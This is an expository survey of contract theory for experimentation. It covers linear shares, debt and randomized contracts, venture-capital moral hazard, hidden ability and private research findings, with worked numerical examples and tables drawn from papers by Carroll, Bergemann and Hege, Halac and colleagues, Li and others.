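These results assume that the principal knows only one of the agent's boxes. If she knows several, she generally cannot guarantee herself their full surplus, though the best contract still pays the agent nothing for the smallest prizes. The problem is easier if the boxes belong to different agents. She can approach the agents in order of their known indices, offer each a debt contract at his own index, and stop once she holds a prize above the next index. If one agent has B and another has A, this guarantees her 6.8.

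### When the principal learns from one agent to the next

In Durandard and colleagues' model, the agent explores and the principal waits for the result. In Liu's model, the principal explores by hiring a series of agents, such as gig workers with similar training, who each choose one action and leave. She sees which action each agent chose, including its cost and the odds of each result, and uses this knowledge to write the next contract. Liu admits that this is a strong assumption and suggests thinking of each period as long enough for the principal to work out what the agent is doing.

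What the principal learns depends on how the agents' options are related. Under independent technology, she learns nothing about the next agent's options from the current agent's, so she offers Carroll's share every time. Under advancing technology, later agents keep every earlier option and may gain new ones. Under constant technology, all the agents have the same options, so she also learns from an agent's choice that he had nothing he liked better under that contract.

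In the November 2026 version, Liu proves that a fixed share is optimal in every period under advancing technology, whatever has happened before. Under constant technology, the principal may do best with a more complicated contract if she has already used one, because she knows how agents respond to it. But she loses nothing by starting with a share, and if she does, shares remain optimal throughout.

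The best first share is not the same in the three cases. Suppose there are two periods of equal importance, and the principal knows only project B, again treated as a one-off. Liu's formulas give these results:

| Technology | First share | Guarantee over both periods |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.577 | 2.14 |
| Advancing | 0.624 | 2.76 |
| Constant | 0.530 | 2.97 |

Under advancing technology, the principal gives the first agent a larger share to learn something more useful. If an unknown project yields 1 less than B on average, he will choose it only if it costs less than B by at least his share of that 1. With a larger share, the project must cost even less before he will choose it, and a lower-cost project is more valuable to her in the second period. The increase in the share is greatest when the two periods matter equally. It disappears as the second period becomes all-important,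 because in the worst case the first agent then chooses something almost identical to B, and the principal learns almost nothing whatever share she offers.

Under constant technology, the principal can offer the second agent the first contract again and be sure of doing at least as well as before. She can also add a little to it so that he chooses B instead of what the first agent chose. Both options are worth more to her if the original contract left her a large part of the prize, so she offers the first agent a smaller share. This effect persists as the second period becomes more important, and the best first share stops changing once that period counts at least twice as much as the first.

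Debt lacks the advantage here that it has in search, because no agent can try a long shot and then fall back on B. The principal can also still get B from the second agent if the first chooses poorly.

### Choosing the share at random

Carroll compared only contracts that involve no randomness. Kambhampati showed in 2023 that the principal can improve her guarantee in Carroll's model by choosing at random between two shares. A fixed share might therefore have been optimal only because Carroll left out random contracts, and the best random contract might look quite different.

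In *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts*, Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues (2025) settled the question largely in favour of shares. They prove that for any random choice among contracts, some random choice among shares guarantees the principal at least as much. In the best such scheme, the principal draws the share from a continuous range starting at zero. For the one-off project B, the range ends at about 0.70, half of the draws are below 0.45, and the guarantee rises from 1.07 to 1.83.

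Randomising the share helps the principal because the agent's options then have to be bad for her under many shares at once to hurt her as much. The free project with a 12.7% chance of a 20 hurts her most when the agent's share is 0.577. If she draws a share of 0.4, the agent prefers that project to B by a wide margin, but she keeps more of what it brings. If she draws 0.65, he chooses B. The agent sees the share before he acts, so he doesn't have to gamble on which share he will get.

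The gain from randomising can be very large. Kambhampati and colleagues show that the ratio between the two guarantees grows without limit as the cost of the known project approaches its expected prize. But the gain depends on when the principal draws the share. If the agent's options are already settled, as they are when they depend on his skills, a draw just before she makes the offer can't affect them. If the worst-case options could instead depend on the share she drew, randomising would gain her nothing.

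It also gains her nothing in the search problem with one known box. The debt contract already guarantees her the whole surplus of that box, and no contract can guarantee more because the agent may have no other box. The principal in Carroll's model has room to improve because her best fixed share guarantees her only 1.07 of a surplus of 4.

### What if the principal can put odds on what she does not know?

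Planning for the worst case may be too pessimistic for a principal who has hired many similar agents and has a fair idea of how they differ. In *Bayesian Analysis of Linear Contracts*, Alon, Dütting and colleagues (2022) consider a principal who knows every action the agent could take but not his cost of effort. She knows only how this cost is distributed among agents and wants to maximise her average earnings.

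If the principal knew the agent's cost exactly, a fixed share could reduce her payoff by a factor that grows with the number of actions, as it does for the boxes with prizes of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. Alon and colleagues show that this loss is bounded when there is enough uncertainty, meaning that enough of the total surplus comes from agents whose costs are well above the lowest. Suppose a fraction q of agents have costs below some level c, and a fraction η of the maximum possible surplus comes from agents with costs above c/α. A share α then earns the principal at least (1 − α)ηq of that maximum, however many actions there are.

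A wide range of possible costs does not by itself make a fixed share close to the best contract. The box with a prize of 1,000 costs 996.3 to open, so it is not worth opening for an agent whose costs are just 0.4% higher. If all the valuable actions are like this, nearly all the surplus comes from the agents with the lowest costs, and the principal can design the contract as if she knew she was dealing with one of them. A contract that pays almost exactly 996.3 for the 1,000 can then do far better than a share.

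Some of the guarantees are modest. If the possible costs start at zero and higher costs are never more likely than lower ones, some fixed share earns at least a quarter of the maximum surplus. If the lowest cost is above zero, the guarantee falls to a ninth, provided that agents with up to three times that cost account for no more than a third of the surplus. Even the best contract usually earns less than the maximum surplus, so using a fixed share loses less than these fractions suggest. If costs are spread evenly from zero up to a level at which the agent is not worth motivating, the theorem of Alon and colleagues implies that a share of one half is exactly optimal.

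### What drives the different answers

The case for a share in Carroll's model depends on the agent choosing only once, since that choice may be a bad gamble. If he can try again after a failure, the greater risk to the principal is that he settles for a small prize, so she does better to pay nothing for one. In Liu's model, the principal can return to a known project with the next agent, but the case for a share still holds because each agent chooses only once. In the model of Alon and colleagues, a share does well for a different reason. Agents' costs vary so widely that the principal would not gain much by tailoring the contract to one of them.

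A client who commissions a single piece of work from a stranger is closer to Carroll's principal. The buyer with a house-hunter is closer to the principal in Durandard and colleagues' model, since the house-hunter can always visit another house. But the buyer would have to set the threshold by the house's value to her rather than by its price.

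## Why does pay become harder to set as the agent learns?

When a project may be worthless, each failure makes the agent less hopeful, so he needs a larger bonus to keep trying. The principal can work out how much larger only if she knows how often he has tried. If he secretly does nothing for a month, she counts the month as a failure and becomes more pessimistic, but he is as hopeful as before because he has learned nothing. She then sets a bonus large enough for a discouraged agent, which is more than he needs.

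### Two trials

Suppose a project is good with probability 1/2, and a trial of a good project succeeds with probability 1/2. Each trial costs the agent 1 in effort, and only one success is needed. The agent has no money to pay upfront, and neither side minds waiting. At the start, the principal commits to the bonus she will pay for a success in each period. She pays nothing for a failure, since the agent can fail without making any effort.

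If there is time for only one trial, which succeeds with probability 1/4, a bonus of 4 just covers the agent's effort and leaves him no rent.

Now suppose there is time for two trials. If the agent works in the first period and fails, his belief that the project is good falls to 1/3. The second trial then succeeds with probability 1/6, so it needs a bonus of 6. A bonus of 4 is no longer enough for the first trial, because the agent does better by skipping it. If he takes the first period off, he still believes that the project is good with probability 1/2, so in the second period he has a 1/4 chance of earning 6. That is worth 1.5 on average, or 0.5 after subtracting 1 for his effort. Working in both periods for bonuses of 4 and 6 would leave him with nothing on average after effort, so he takes the first period off, and the principal can't tell.

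To make him work in the first period, its bonus b must satisfy

b/4 − 1 ≥ 0.5,

which gives b = 6. The principal therefore pays 6 for a success in either period, and the agent earns a rent of 0.5.

All of this rent comes from the difference in beliefs. Suppose instead that the chance of success fell from 1/4 to 1/6 simply because time had passed. The second trial would then be no more attractive to an agent who had been idle than to one who had worked, and bonuses of 4 and 6 would be enough.

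The rent makes the principal give up too early. The second trial happens only if the first fails, so it costs 0.75 in effort on average, and it adds 1/8 to the overall chance of success. The first best therefore includes it whenever a success is worth more than 6. The principal must also pay the rent of 0.5 if she allows a second trial, which raises its cost to 1.25, so she wants it only if a success is worth more than 10. If a success is worth 8, she earns 1 by offering a bonus of 4 and closing the project after one failure, but only 0.75 by paying for two trials. Closing the project early loses the principal and agent a combined 0.25.

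If the agent could pay 0.5 at the start, the principal would recover the rent and continue whenever a success was worth more than 6. So hidden effort and private beliefs cause early stopping in this example only because the agent has limited liability.

### The price of the last trial

The same calculation for longer projects gives the results below. In each case, the bonus is the same in every period.

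| Trials allowed | Bonus for a success | Agent's rent | First best includes the last trial if a success is worth more than | Principal includes it if a success is worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.5 | 6 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 2 | 10 | 34 |
| 4 | 18 | 5.5 | 18 | 130 |

When the bonus is constant and nobody minds waiting, the agent cares only about how many trials he makes. If he takes a period off at any stage, he loses the last and least promising trial. The bonus must be large enough to make that trial worth his effort, and the same bonus applies to earlier trials, which he would have made for less. Adding a trial at the end therefore raises the bonus the principal must offer for every earlier trial.

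The gap between what is efficient and what the principal will pay for therefore widens quickly. If a success is worth 100, it is efficient to give up after six failures, but the principal gives up after three.

### An entrepreneur who can pocket the money

Bergemann and Hege (1997), in *Venture Capital Financing, Moral Hazard and Learning*, study this problem in a start-up. An investor, the principal, supplies money in each period. The entrepreneur has no money of his own and can either invest hers in the project or divert it to himself. Investors compete for the project, so they only break even and the entrepreneur keeps any remaining surplus. If the project succeeds, the contract gives him a share of the prize, and the size of that share depends on when the success comes.

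Suppose each trial now requires 1 of the investor's money, with the same probabilities as before. If there are two rounds of funding, the entrepreneur must receive 6 for a success in the second round, as in the effort example, but 7 for a success in the first. Bergemann and Hege trace such payments to three sources, which here contribute as follows:

- He needs 4 to give up the money he could pocket today.
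- He needs another 1 because a success ends the funding, and the next round would be worth 1 to him.
- He needs a further 2 because, if he diverts the money, he knows that the project is still as promising as before. The second-round payment of 6 is then worth 1.5 to him instead of 1, and he succeeds in the first round only a quarter of the time, so it takes 2 to offset the difference of 0.5.

Bergemann and Hege describe the entrepreneur's share as the value of an option, because he can divert one round of funding and still have the rest of the contract ahead of him. The option is worth more when the contract has longer to run and when a round of honest work would change beliefs more, which corresponds to a more volatile underlying value in a financial option. The option loses value as the end approaches, so his share eventually falls. With three rounds and no discounting, he must receive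 12, 11 and then 10. If he is impatient, waiting is less attractive to him, and his share may rise before it falls.

This fits the cited evidence that founders' stakes shrink from one funding round to the next. That evidence only weakly supports the model, though, because a founder's percentage also shrinks whenever the company sells new shares to raise money.

### Why the funding stops too soon

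If investors fund the project one round at a time, each round costs 1 but must bring in an expected return of at least 2 on its own. The investor needs an expected 1 to cover the money she puts in, and the entrepreneur needs an expected 1 to leave that money in the project.

In general, let R be the value of a success and c the cost of funding per unit of success probability in a good project. Funding should stop when the believed probability that the project is good falls to c/R, but it stops earlier, at 2c/R. In the example, c is 2, because spending 1 gives a good project a 1/2 chance of success.

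A long-term contract helps because the investor only has to break even over the whole project. She takes more of the prize if it comes early and accepts an expected loss on later rounds. Without discounting, the three arrangements compare as follows.

| Trial | Efficient if a success is worth at least | Funded round by round if it is worth at least | Funded under a long-term contract if it is worth at least |
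|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Second | 6 | 12 | 11.33 |
| Third | 10 | 20 | 16.86 |

When a success is worth 11.33, for example, the investor expects to make 0.08 on the first trial and to lose 0.11 on the second. The second trial takes place three times in four, so she breaks even.

The improvement is modest because the long-term contract also tempts the entrepreneur to wait. An entrepreneur who knows more money is coming needs a larger share to use today's money properly. Bergemann and Hege prove that funding under the contract never continues past the efficient stopping point and may end before it. A more valuable prize extends the funding but also makes the efficient stopping point later, so the gap between them doesn't necessarily close.

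They also consider two ways to reduce the rent directly. One is for the investor to pay to monitor how the entrepreneur uses the money, which they find she should do towards the end. The effort example shows the main reason. If the principal could watch one of the two trials and simply reimburse the agent's effort, watching either would eliminate the rent of 0.5. Watching the second costs less on average because she has to do it only if the first fails.

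The other way is to replace the agent. In the effort example, the principal could offer one agent 4 for the first trial and, if it failed, offer a new agent 6 for the second. Neither agent could gain by waiting. The principal would reach the first best if the new agent were just as capable and needed no time to catch up. Replacement achieves less in the start-up example, because every new manager can pocket the money and must receive an expected payment of 1 not to. Even if managers change every period, funding stops at a belief of 2c/R.

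### When the investor can see where the money went

Bergemann and Hege (2001), in *The Financing of Innovation*, consider whether the investor's difficulties would shrink if she could see what the entrepreneur did with her money. They compare a case in which the use of funds is hidden with one in which the investor sees everything but can't prove it in court. In both cases, they assume that she can't commit to future funding decisions and that the entrepreneur proposes new terms each period.

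Observing the entrepreneur also creates a problem, because he could keep diverting the money indefinitely. When the investor sees him divert it, she knows that nobody has learned anything about the project. Its prospects are unchanged, so she has the same reason to accept when he proposes the same deal again. She might threaten to cut him off after the first offence, but both would then have a reason to renegotiate, so Bergemann and Hege rule out such threats.

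The problem arises even if everyone knows that the project is good. Suppose funding costs 1 a year, success arrives at a rate of 0.5 a year, a success is worth 9, and the interest rate is 10%. The project takes two years on average, so the investor needs 2 of the 9 to break even, which leaves 7 for the entrepreneur. At full funding, honest work is worth 5.83 to the entrepreneur, while pocketing the funding of 1 a year for ever is worth 10. The investor therefore has to slow the funding down. At half speed, both are worth 5, so the entrepreneur is willing to work.

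When the project may be bad, each honest failure leaves less to share, so the investor has to slow the funding further. Funding becomes very slow as the belief that the project is good approaches 2c/R.

The entrepreneur can't start again in this way if the investor can't see what he does. She becomes more pessimistic after every funded period without a success, whether or not he used the money on the project, and eventually she stops funding him. This limits how much he can gain by waiting, but he must now also be paid to give up the chance to mislead her about the project. If the prize is high enough, any slow funding comes at the beginning, when he has the most future funding to look forward to, and funding speeds up later. Funding still ends when the belief in the project falls to 2c/R, because each side still needs to cover its own c in the last round.

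The 2001 version proves that, at every belief, funding is at least as fast when the investor can't see how her money is used as when she can. The entrepreneur is therefore better off unobserved, while the investor breaks even either way. The abstract of the published article, Bergemann and Hege (2005), describes a tradeoff between the lack of commitment in one case and the information rents in the other, but does not rank the two cases.

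*Learning, Experimentation and Information Design* (Hörner and Skrzypacz, 2016) describes a similar effect in teams, using a model by Bonatti and Hörner in which partners share the benefit of a breakthrough but each bears the cost of his own effort. If the others see a partner shirk, they don't blame the project for the lack of results, so they stay optimistic and work harder later. Shirking is therefore more attractive to a partner when the others can see it.

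### A principal who cannot promise to stop

In the effort example with a success worth 8, the principal's best plan was to offer 4 and close the project after one failure. This plan depends on her keeping her word. Once the first trial has failed, a second trial with a bonus of 6 would give her a 1/6 chance of keeping 2 of the 8, or 0.33 on average, so she wants to continue. If the agent expects her to continue, a bonus of 4 no longer makes him work in the first period.

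*Incentives for experimenting agents* (Hörner and Samuelson, 2013) studies a principal who funds experiments and makes the offers but can't commit to later ones. The more the agent expects to earn after a failure, the more she must pay him to work now, because success would forfeit those later earnings. Hörner and Samuelson call this a dynamic agency cost. Generous terms next month make this month's effort more expensive, even if they are reasonable when she offers them.

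One response is to delay the funding deliberately. Suppose the project in the effort example has to end after two periods anyway. If the principal offers nothing in the first, the agent has only one trial and no later one to wait for. A bonus of 4 is then enough, and the principal earns 1, as much as if she could commit to stopping. In this example she loses nothing by wasting the first period, because neither side minds waiting. Hörner and Samuelson's model has no fixed last period, but delay still makes later periods worth less to the agent, which reduces the pay needed for effort today.

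Delay occurs in equilibria where each side's actions depend mainly on current beliefs about the project. The principal can do better in equilibria where actions also depend on past events. The efficient ones begin with as much experimentation as possible. If no success comes, both sides switch to the worst equilibrium for the rest of the relationship. Early effort is the most valuable because the project is then most likely to be good, and the agent has little reason to save his effort for a bleak later phase. The switch is credible without a contract because, once it happens, neither side can gain by changing its behavior alone.

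A long-term contract can therefore help a principal commit either to continuing or to stopping. An efficient plan may require continuing at a loss, which an investor who funds one round at a time can't promise to do. Hörner and Samuelson's principal can't promise to stop while another trial is still profitable, although that promise would reduce what she must pay for earlier effort. But even with full commitment, the principal in the effort example drops any project worth between 6 and 10 after one failure, because she still has to pay the agent not to wait.

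### When work produces something every month

In the models so far, the principal sees nothing until a success ends the project. But many agents produce output in every period, and that output depends on their effort, luck and something neither side knows at first, such as how good the agent is at the job.

*Learning, Termination, and Payout Policy in Dynamic Incentive Contracts*, by DeMarzo and Sannikov (2017), models a firm that the principal can close if its prospects look poor. If the agent shirks, output falls and so does her estimate of future profits. The agent knows that he caused the low output, and he can earn rents from the difference between his estimate and hers. As with the start-up, the threat of an early end helps limit these rents. If a young firm performs poorly, the principal permanently raises the level of estimated profitability below which she will close it.

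Prat and Jovanovic (2014), in *Dynamic contracts when the agent's quality is unknown*, study a principal who can commit to a long-term contract with a risk-averse agent. If the agent shirks, the principal underestimates his ability and expects less of him, so he can later meet her expectations with less effort, or exceed them and earn more. To deter this, she must tie his pay more closely to output than she would if she knew his ability. This exposes him to more risk, so she has to pay him more to compensate. The uncertainty is therefore costly even without limited liability.

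In this model the problem eases with time. The principal's estimate of the agent's ability combines her initial opinion with all the output she has seen, so each new observation counts for less. For example, if her initial opinion carries as much weight as one period of output, producing one unit less lowers her estimate by 1/2 in the first period but by only 1/11 in the tenth. She can therefore loosen the link between pay and output as she learns how able the agent is.

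In *The Curse of Long Horizons*, Bhaskar and Mailath (2018) reach a bleaker conclusion about a principal who can offer only one period's contract at a time. Here the unknown is the job's difficulty, and the agent is again risk-averse and has no limited liability. They prove that, if she wants effort in every period, his gain from shirking and so misleading her grows at least in proportion to the time remaining, even though both sides eventually learn the truth and their beliefs converge. The result requires some conditions on how output depends on effort and difficulty, which hold when each period has only two possible outcomes.

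The gain builds up backwards from the last period. In that period, an agent who is more optimistic than the principal earns a rent from a contract meant for someone as pessimistic as she is. To stop him from shirking in the period before, she must offer larger rewards for good results in that period. Larger rewards are worth more to an optimist, so the rewards one period earlier must be larger still. Each extra period adds to the incentives needed at the start, even if beliefs have almost converged by the end. As a result, the agent bears more risk and his expected pay rises. In a long enough relationship, it is never best for the principal to demand effort all the time.

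This result holds only if the agent's outside options do not depend too much on what the principal learns. If her opinion largely determines what other employers would pay him, shirking damages his prospects. His concern for his reputation can then outweigh the gain from misleading her, in which case learning gives him a reason to work.

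## What if the agent also knows things the principal does not?

In the learning models so far, the principal and the agent start with the same information, and their beliefs diverge only if the agent secretly stops working. But an agent often knows from the start how good he is at the job, and he may later see promising signs that nobody else can recognize. The principal would like to tailor the contract to what the agent knows, but the agent will reveal it only if telling the truth leaves him at least as well off as staying silent or lying.

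### When hiding one thing costs nothing

Halac and colleagues study an agent who privately knows whether his ability is high or low. His ability is the chance λ that a trial succeeds if the project is good. Neither side knows whether the project is good. The principal offers a menu of contracts and lets the agent choose. In the main version of the model, she can charge him an upfront fee.

The project in the earlier effort example is good with probability 1/2. Each trial costs the agent 1, a success is worth 8, and neither side minds waiting. Suppose λ, the chance that a trial of a good project succeeds, is 1/2 for a less able agent and 3/4 for an able one. Either agent should give up after two failures. The project is then worth 1.25 with the less able agent and 2.125 with the able one.

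If the principal knows the agent's ability but can't see his effort, she sells him the project for 1.25 or 2.125, depending on his ability. If she can see his effort but doesn't know his ability, she pays him 1 for each trial and no bonus. He then breaks even whatever ability he reports, so he has no reason to lie. She collects the whole surplus in both cases.

Neither solution works when the principal can't see the agent's ability or effort. She can't reimburse trials she doesn't observe, so she has to pay for success, and an able agent succeeds more easily. Any contract that gets a less able agent to work without a loss therefore earns an able agent a profit.

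### Why the less able agent stops too soon

Suppose the principal offers the less able agent a bonus of 6 for a success in either of two periods and charges him 0.5 for the contract. He just breaks even. An able agent who takes the same contract has a 3/8 chance of success from one trial, the same chance the less able agent has from two. He skips the second trial and saves its expected cost of 0.75.

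The principal must let him earn 0.75 from his own contract to stop him from choosing this one. She can do so by selling him the whole project for 1.375 instead of 2.125. A less able agent would lose money at that price, so he stays with the contract meant for him.

The principal can reduce the able agent's rent by allowing the less able agent only one trial, with a bonus of 4 and no fee. An able agent would earn 0.5 from that contract, so she can charge him 1.625 for the project. With this change, she loses 0.25 if the agent is less able and gains 0.25 if he is able. She can also refuse to employ less able agents and charge able ones the full 2.125. Her best choice depends on how common able agents are.

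| Share of able agents | Principal earns if the less able agent gets two trials | One trial | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.30 | 1.25 | 0.85 |
| 60% | 1.33 | 1.38 | 1.28 |
| 70% | 1.34 | 1.44 | 1.49 |

Halac and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. The able agent explores for the efficient length of time, and the less able agent never explores for longer than is efficient and usually stops sooner. The principal cannot deter the able agent from taking the less able agent's contract by making that contract too long, because an extra trial beyond the efficient point wastes effort and raises the able agent's rent.

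A pool with more able agents can therefore produce fewer successes, so a low rate of innovation does not prove poor talent. When the share of able agents in the example rises from 40% to 60%, the principal cuts the less able agent's second trial, and the overall chance of success falls from 41% to 38%.

The early stopping also depends on uncertainty about the project's quality. If everyone knew that the project was good, a trial late in the contract would be worth as much as one at the start. A less able agent is far more likely than an able one to still be searching late in the contract, so stopping him early would lose more surplus than it saved in rent. Halac and colleagues find that the principal would then either let him work for the full duration or not employ him.

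### An able agent may have good reason to stop first

Models of hidden ability usually assume that an able agent always wants to do more of the work than a less able one. Economists call this single crossing, and they use it to work out which agent would be tempted by which contract and what he would do under it. The assumption can fail in exploration because an able agent learns more from each failure.

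In the example, if a success is worth 20, it is efficient for the agent to give up after four failures when λ is 1/8, five when λ is 1/4, four when λ is 1/2, and two when λ is 3/4. Greater ability (a higher λ) raises the chance of success for any given belief about the project, but it also makes that belief fall faster after each failure.

This is why the able imitator skipped the second trial. After one failure, his chance of success is 15%, while the less able agent's is 16.7%. A bonus of 6 is just enough to get the less able agent to try again, but it is worth only 0.90 in expectation to the able one. The principal can't assume that an imitator will follow the plan of the agent he imitates, so she has to work out what he would do under each contract she considers.

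Halac and colleagues solve the problem fully when it is efficient for the able agent to explore for longer. In that case, an imitator would work in every period under the optimal contract. When it is efficient for the able agent to stop first or at the same time, they find the optimal contracts only for parties who do not discount the future. They also give an example with discounting in which the imitator would work, take a period off and then work again.

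### Selling the project and buying back the result

The contract for the less able agent amounts to a sale with a buy-back. The principal sells him the project for 0.5 and promises to pay him 6 for a success, although it is worth 8 to her. If she instead sold the project outright to either agent for 1.25, both would explore efficiently, but the able one would earn 0.875 instead of 0.75. The lower buy-back price is still enough to get the less able agent to make his second trial, and it leaves less profit for an agent who succeeds more easily.

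When the future is discounted, the buy-back price rises over time. Let δ be the value today of 1 received next period, and let p be the less able agent's chance of success in period t if he has worked and failed until then. The price in period t is

(1 − δ) × cost/p + δ × (the price in period t + 1).

This makes him indifferent between making a trial now and making it one period later. The last trial is the least promising, so its price must be the highest. Earlier prices can be somewhat lower because he loses something by delaying. Suppose a success is worth 13.2, λ is 1/4 for the less able agent and 1/3 for the able one, and δ is 0.9. If able agents are rare, the less able agent gets three trials at prices of 10.64, 10.93 and 11.11. If δ were 1, all three prices would be 11.11.

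Halac and colleagues compare these terms with contract farming, in which a company sells seed or fertiliser to a farmer and agrees beforehand what it will pay for the crop. The same incentives can also take the form of an advance. Paying the agent 5.5 at the start and taking back 6 if he fails twice gives him the same payoffs as charging him a fee of 0.5 and paying him a bonus of 6 if he succeeds. Publishers do something similar when they reclaim an author's advance for a book that never arrives. However, once the agent has the advance, he would rather walk away. These resemblances are suggestive, but when the paper appeared, nobody had tested whether real buy-back prices follow the formula.

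Limited liability raises what the principal must pay the able agent. If the principal can't charge the fee of 0.5, the less able agent keeps it as rent, and an able agent could earn 1.25 instead of 0.75 by imitating him. Halac and colleagues solve this version for the case where there is no discounting and the able agent should explore for longer than the less able one. Both agents then typically stop too early, though the less able one still stops no later than the able one. *Clarifications for “Optimal Contracts for Experimentation”* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2017) adds that the less able agent earns a rent only if his contract lasts more than one period, as in the earlier effort example.

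### Paying for failure

Contract length can also separate agents whose effort is not hidden. In Gomes, Gottlieb and Maestri (2016), *Experimentation and Project Selection*, an entrepreneur knows better than the investor how likely his project is to be good. That alone costs the investor nothing, because she can reimburse the income he gives up elsewhere and keep all the project's revenue. She does lose if only he knows how much that income is. She then offers contracts of different lengths, and entrepreneurs with better alternatives choose shorter ones. Too few entrepreneurs explore, and those who do stop too early. Under a condition on how the alternatives are distributed, she can use simple contracts that combine a lump sum with a share of revenue. Entrepreneurs with better projects accept a smaller lump sum in exchange for a larger share.

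A lump sum goes to the agent whether he succeeds or fails. The principal may even want to pay him specifically for failing, if failure helps show which kind of agent he is.

Khalil, Lawarree and Rodivilov (2020), in *Learning from Failures*, consider an agent who runs experiments and then makes the product regardless of the results. The experiments look for evidence that production will be expensive, and an able agent is more likely to find it if it exists. The principal can see the agent's effort but not his ability, and she must always cover his expected production cost. An able agent who finds nothing has good reason to expect low costs. If he has pretended to be less able, the principal overestimates his costs and pays him too much. In some cases the less able agent also wants to lie, hoping to collect the able agent's reward.

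When each agent is tempted to take the other's contract, the principal pays each for results that the other is less likely to produce. She rewards the able agent for a discovery in the first period. She rewards the less able agent either for finding nothing or for a discovery in the last period, depending on how many experiments the contract allows. Suppose costs are high with probability 1/2, and an experiment detects this with probability 0.4 for the able agent and 0.2 for the less able one. After four experiments, the able agent is 0.80 times as likely as the less able one to have found nothing, and 0.84 times as likely to have made the discovery in the fourth period. Paying the less able agent for finding nothing therefore deters the able agent more effectively. With five experiments the ratios are 0.81 and 0.63, so she should pay for a discovery in the last period instead. Contracts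 are shorter when experiments are expensive, which favours paying for failure.

Paying for failure is riskier when effort is hidden, because an idle agent always fails. *Rewarding success and failure* (Khalil, Lawarrée and Rodivilov, 2024) shows that paying for failure can still be worthwhile. In the model, a success reveals that production will be cheap, and the agent privately knows how likely this is. An optimist may claim to be a pessimist so that the principal covers a higher expected cost. A pessimist may claim to be an optimist and then skip the experiments, and because he has seen fewer real failures than the principal thinks, he can end up expecting lower costs than she does.

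If the experiments are accurate and cheap enough, both temptations matter, and the principal rewards the pessimist if every experiment fails. She waits until the end to pay this reward because repeated failure separates the two agents better. For instance, suppose an experiment always has an 80% chance of revealing low costs when they exist, and the optimist and pessimist put the probability of low costs at 80% and 30%. The pessimist is then 2.1 times as likely as the optimist to fail once and 3.1 times as likely to fail twice. To keep the pessimist working, the principal must raise his reward for success in every period by the amount of the failure reward, so he is still paid more for succeeding. When experiments are inaccurate and costly, the pay needed to motivate effort can be large enough to keep both agents honest, and she then rewards only success.

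The pessimist also explores for longer than is efficient, the opposite of what the less able agent does in the model of Halac and colleagues. The difference arises because production follows exploration. An optimist who lied gains when production starts with the cost still unknown, and more experiments make that less likely.

### Findings that only the agent sees

A scientist developing a drug may see something promising under the microscope years before a trial shows that the drug works. Li (2026), in *Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings*, studies how to pay an agent when only he knows whether and when he has made such a finding. A finding has no value in itself, but only a good project can produce one, so it proves to the agent that the project is good. A success is more likely from a good project but can also come from a bad one, and a bad project is not worth working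 on. The principal sees successes but not effort, and the agent has limited liability.

In Li's main example, the project is good with probability 3/4. A trial costs the agent 1 and succeeds with probability 1/2 if the project is good and 1/10 if it is bad. A trial of a good project also has a 1/10 chance of producing a finding. A success is worth 8, and there is no discounting.

If the principal could see findings, she would offer a bonus of 3.68 for a success in each of the first three periods and close the project if those three periods produced neither a success nor a finding. After a finding, she would cut the bonus to 2 and let the agent work until he succeeded. A bonus of 2 would just cover his effort, because he would then know that he had an even chance of success in each period.

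That contract fails when findings are private. An agent who makes a finding in the first period gains nothing by reporting it, since his bonus falls to 2. If he conceals it, he can work for two more periods at 3.68, which is worth 1.26 to him after effort. He has no reason to fake a finding, because that would only get him the bonus of 2, which is too low for someone unsure about the project.

The principal could make him honest by paying him more after a report. She would have to give him as much as he could earn by keeping quiet, though, and Li proves that she then gains nothing from using the reports. An optimal contract simply posts a schedule of bonuses in advance:

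| Period | Bonus for a success | Who works |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.57 | Everyone |
| 2 | 3.61 | Everyone |
| 3 | 3.68 | Everyone |
| 4 onwards | 2.00 | Only an agent with a finding |

Li calls the first three periods the research stage and the rest the development stage. After three periods without news, an agent without a finding expects only 0.42 from a bonus of 2, so he gives up. An agent with a finding keeps working until he succeeds. The principal can therefore tell whether the agent has a finding, without asking him, by whether he keeps working.

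The principal doesn't pay more for findings, though they are useful to her, because such pay is especially attractive to an agent who has misbehaved. An agent who has secretly been idle is more optimistic about the project than an honest one, so he expects more findings for every success. An agent who has concealed a finding already has something to report. She therefore prefers to pay for success and to give the agent just enough to make him willing to report a finding. The posted schedule gives him exactly that amount.

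Li shows that the same schedule is optimal even if the agent can prove his findings and so can't fake one. There is some evidence that researchers do hold back results. In a 1997 survey by Blumenthal and colleagues, which Li cites, 19.8% of life-science faculty said they had delayed publishing results by more than six months at least once in the previous three years, though this does not show that pay was the reason.

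Li also points to the US National Institutes of Health, which uses annual progress reports to decide whether to continue a grant but generally sets each year's amount when it first makes the award. The comparison is loose because a grant is a budget, not a bonus for success.

### Two reasons for a bonus to rise

In Halac and colleagues' model, bonuses rise because the agent becomes more pessimistic and both sides discount the future. Without discounting, the bonuses are constant. Li's research bonuses rise even without discounting, because work offers the agent a second reward, the chance of a finding he can use later. A finding in the first period is worth 1.23 to him because he can use it in two more well-paid periods. A finding in the second period is worth 0.84, and one in the third is worth nothing because the bonus is about to fall to 2. As this second reward shrinks, the bonus for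 success has to grow.

The difference matters if the agent can also hide a success. In the contracts of Halac and colleagues, the next period's price is always worth less today than the current one. In the example with prices of 10.64 and 10.93, waiting for the second price would bring the agent only 0.9 × 10.93 = 9.84. He therefore reports a success at once, and the principal loses nothing by not seeing it herself. Under Li's schedule, an agent who doesn't mind waiting would hide a first-period success until the third period. Li shows that when the agent can hide a success, there is no discounting and the length of the research stage is given, the principal should post a schedule that never rises. It is either constant throughout or constant during research and lower afterwards.

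### Better information can hurt both sides

Findings help an efficient planner drop bad projects sooner. Under the best contract, however, more frequent findings can leave both the principal and the agent worse off, as in one of Li's examples, where the chance that a trial of a good project produces a finding rises from 35% to 40%.

| | Finding chance 35% | Finding chance 40% |
|---|---|---|
| First-best surplus | 2.6178 | 2.6215 |
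| Length of the research stage | 3 periods | 2 periods |
| Principal's payoff | 2.2445 | 2.2403 |
| Agent's payoff | 0.2503 | 0.0774 |

When findings are more frequent, an agent who works without finding anything loses hope faster. Secretly staying idle therefore preserves more of his optimism, and the principal has to pay him more to prevent it. She responds by cutting the research stage short. The agent loses most of his rent, and she loses a little as well.

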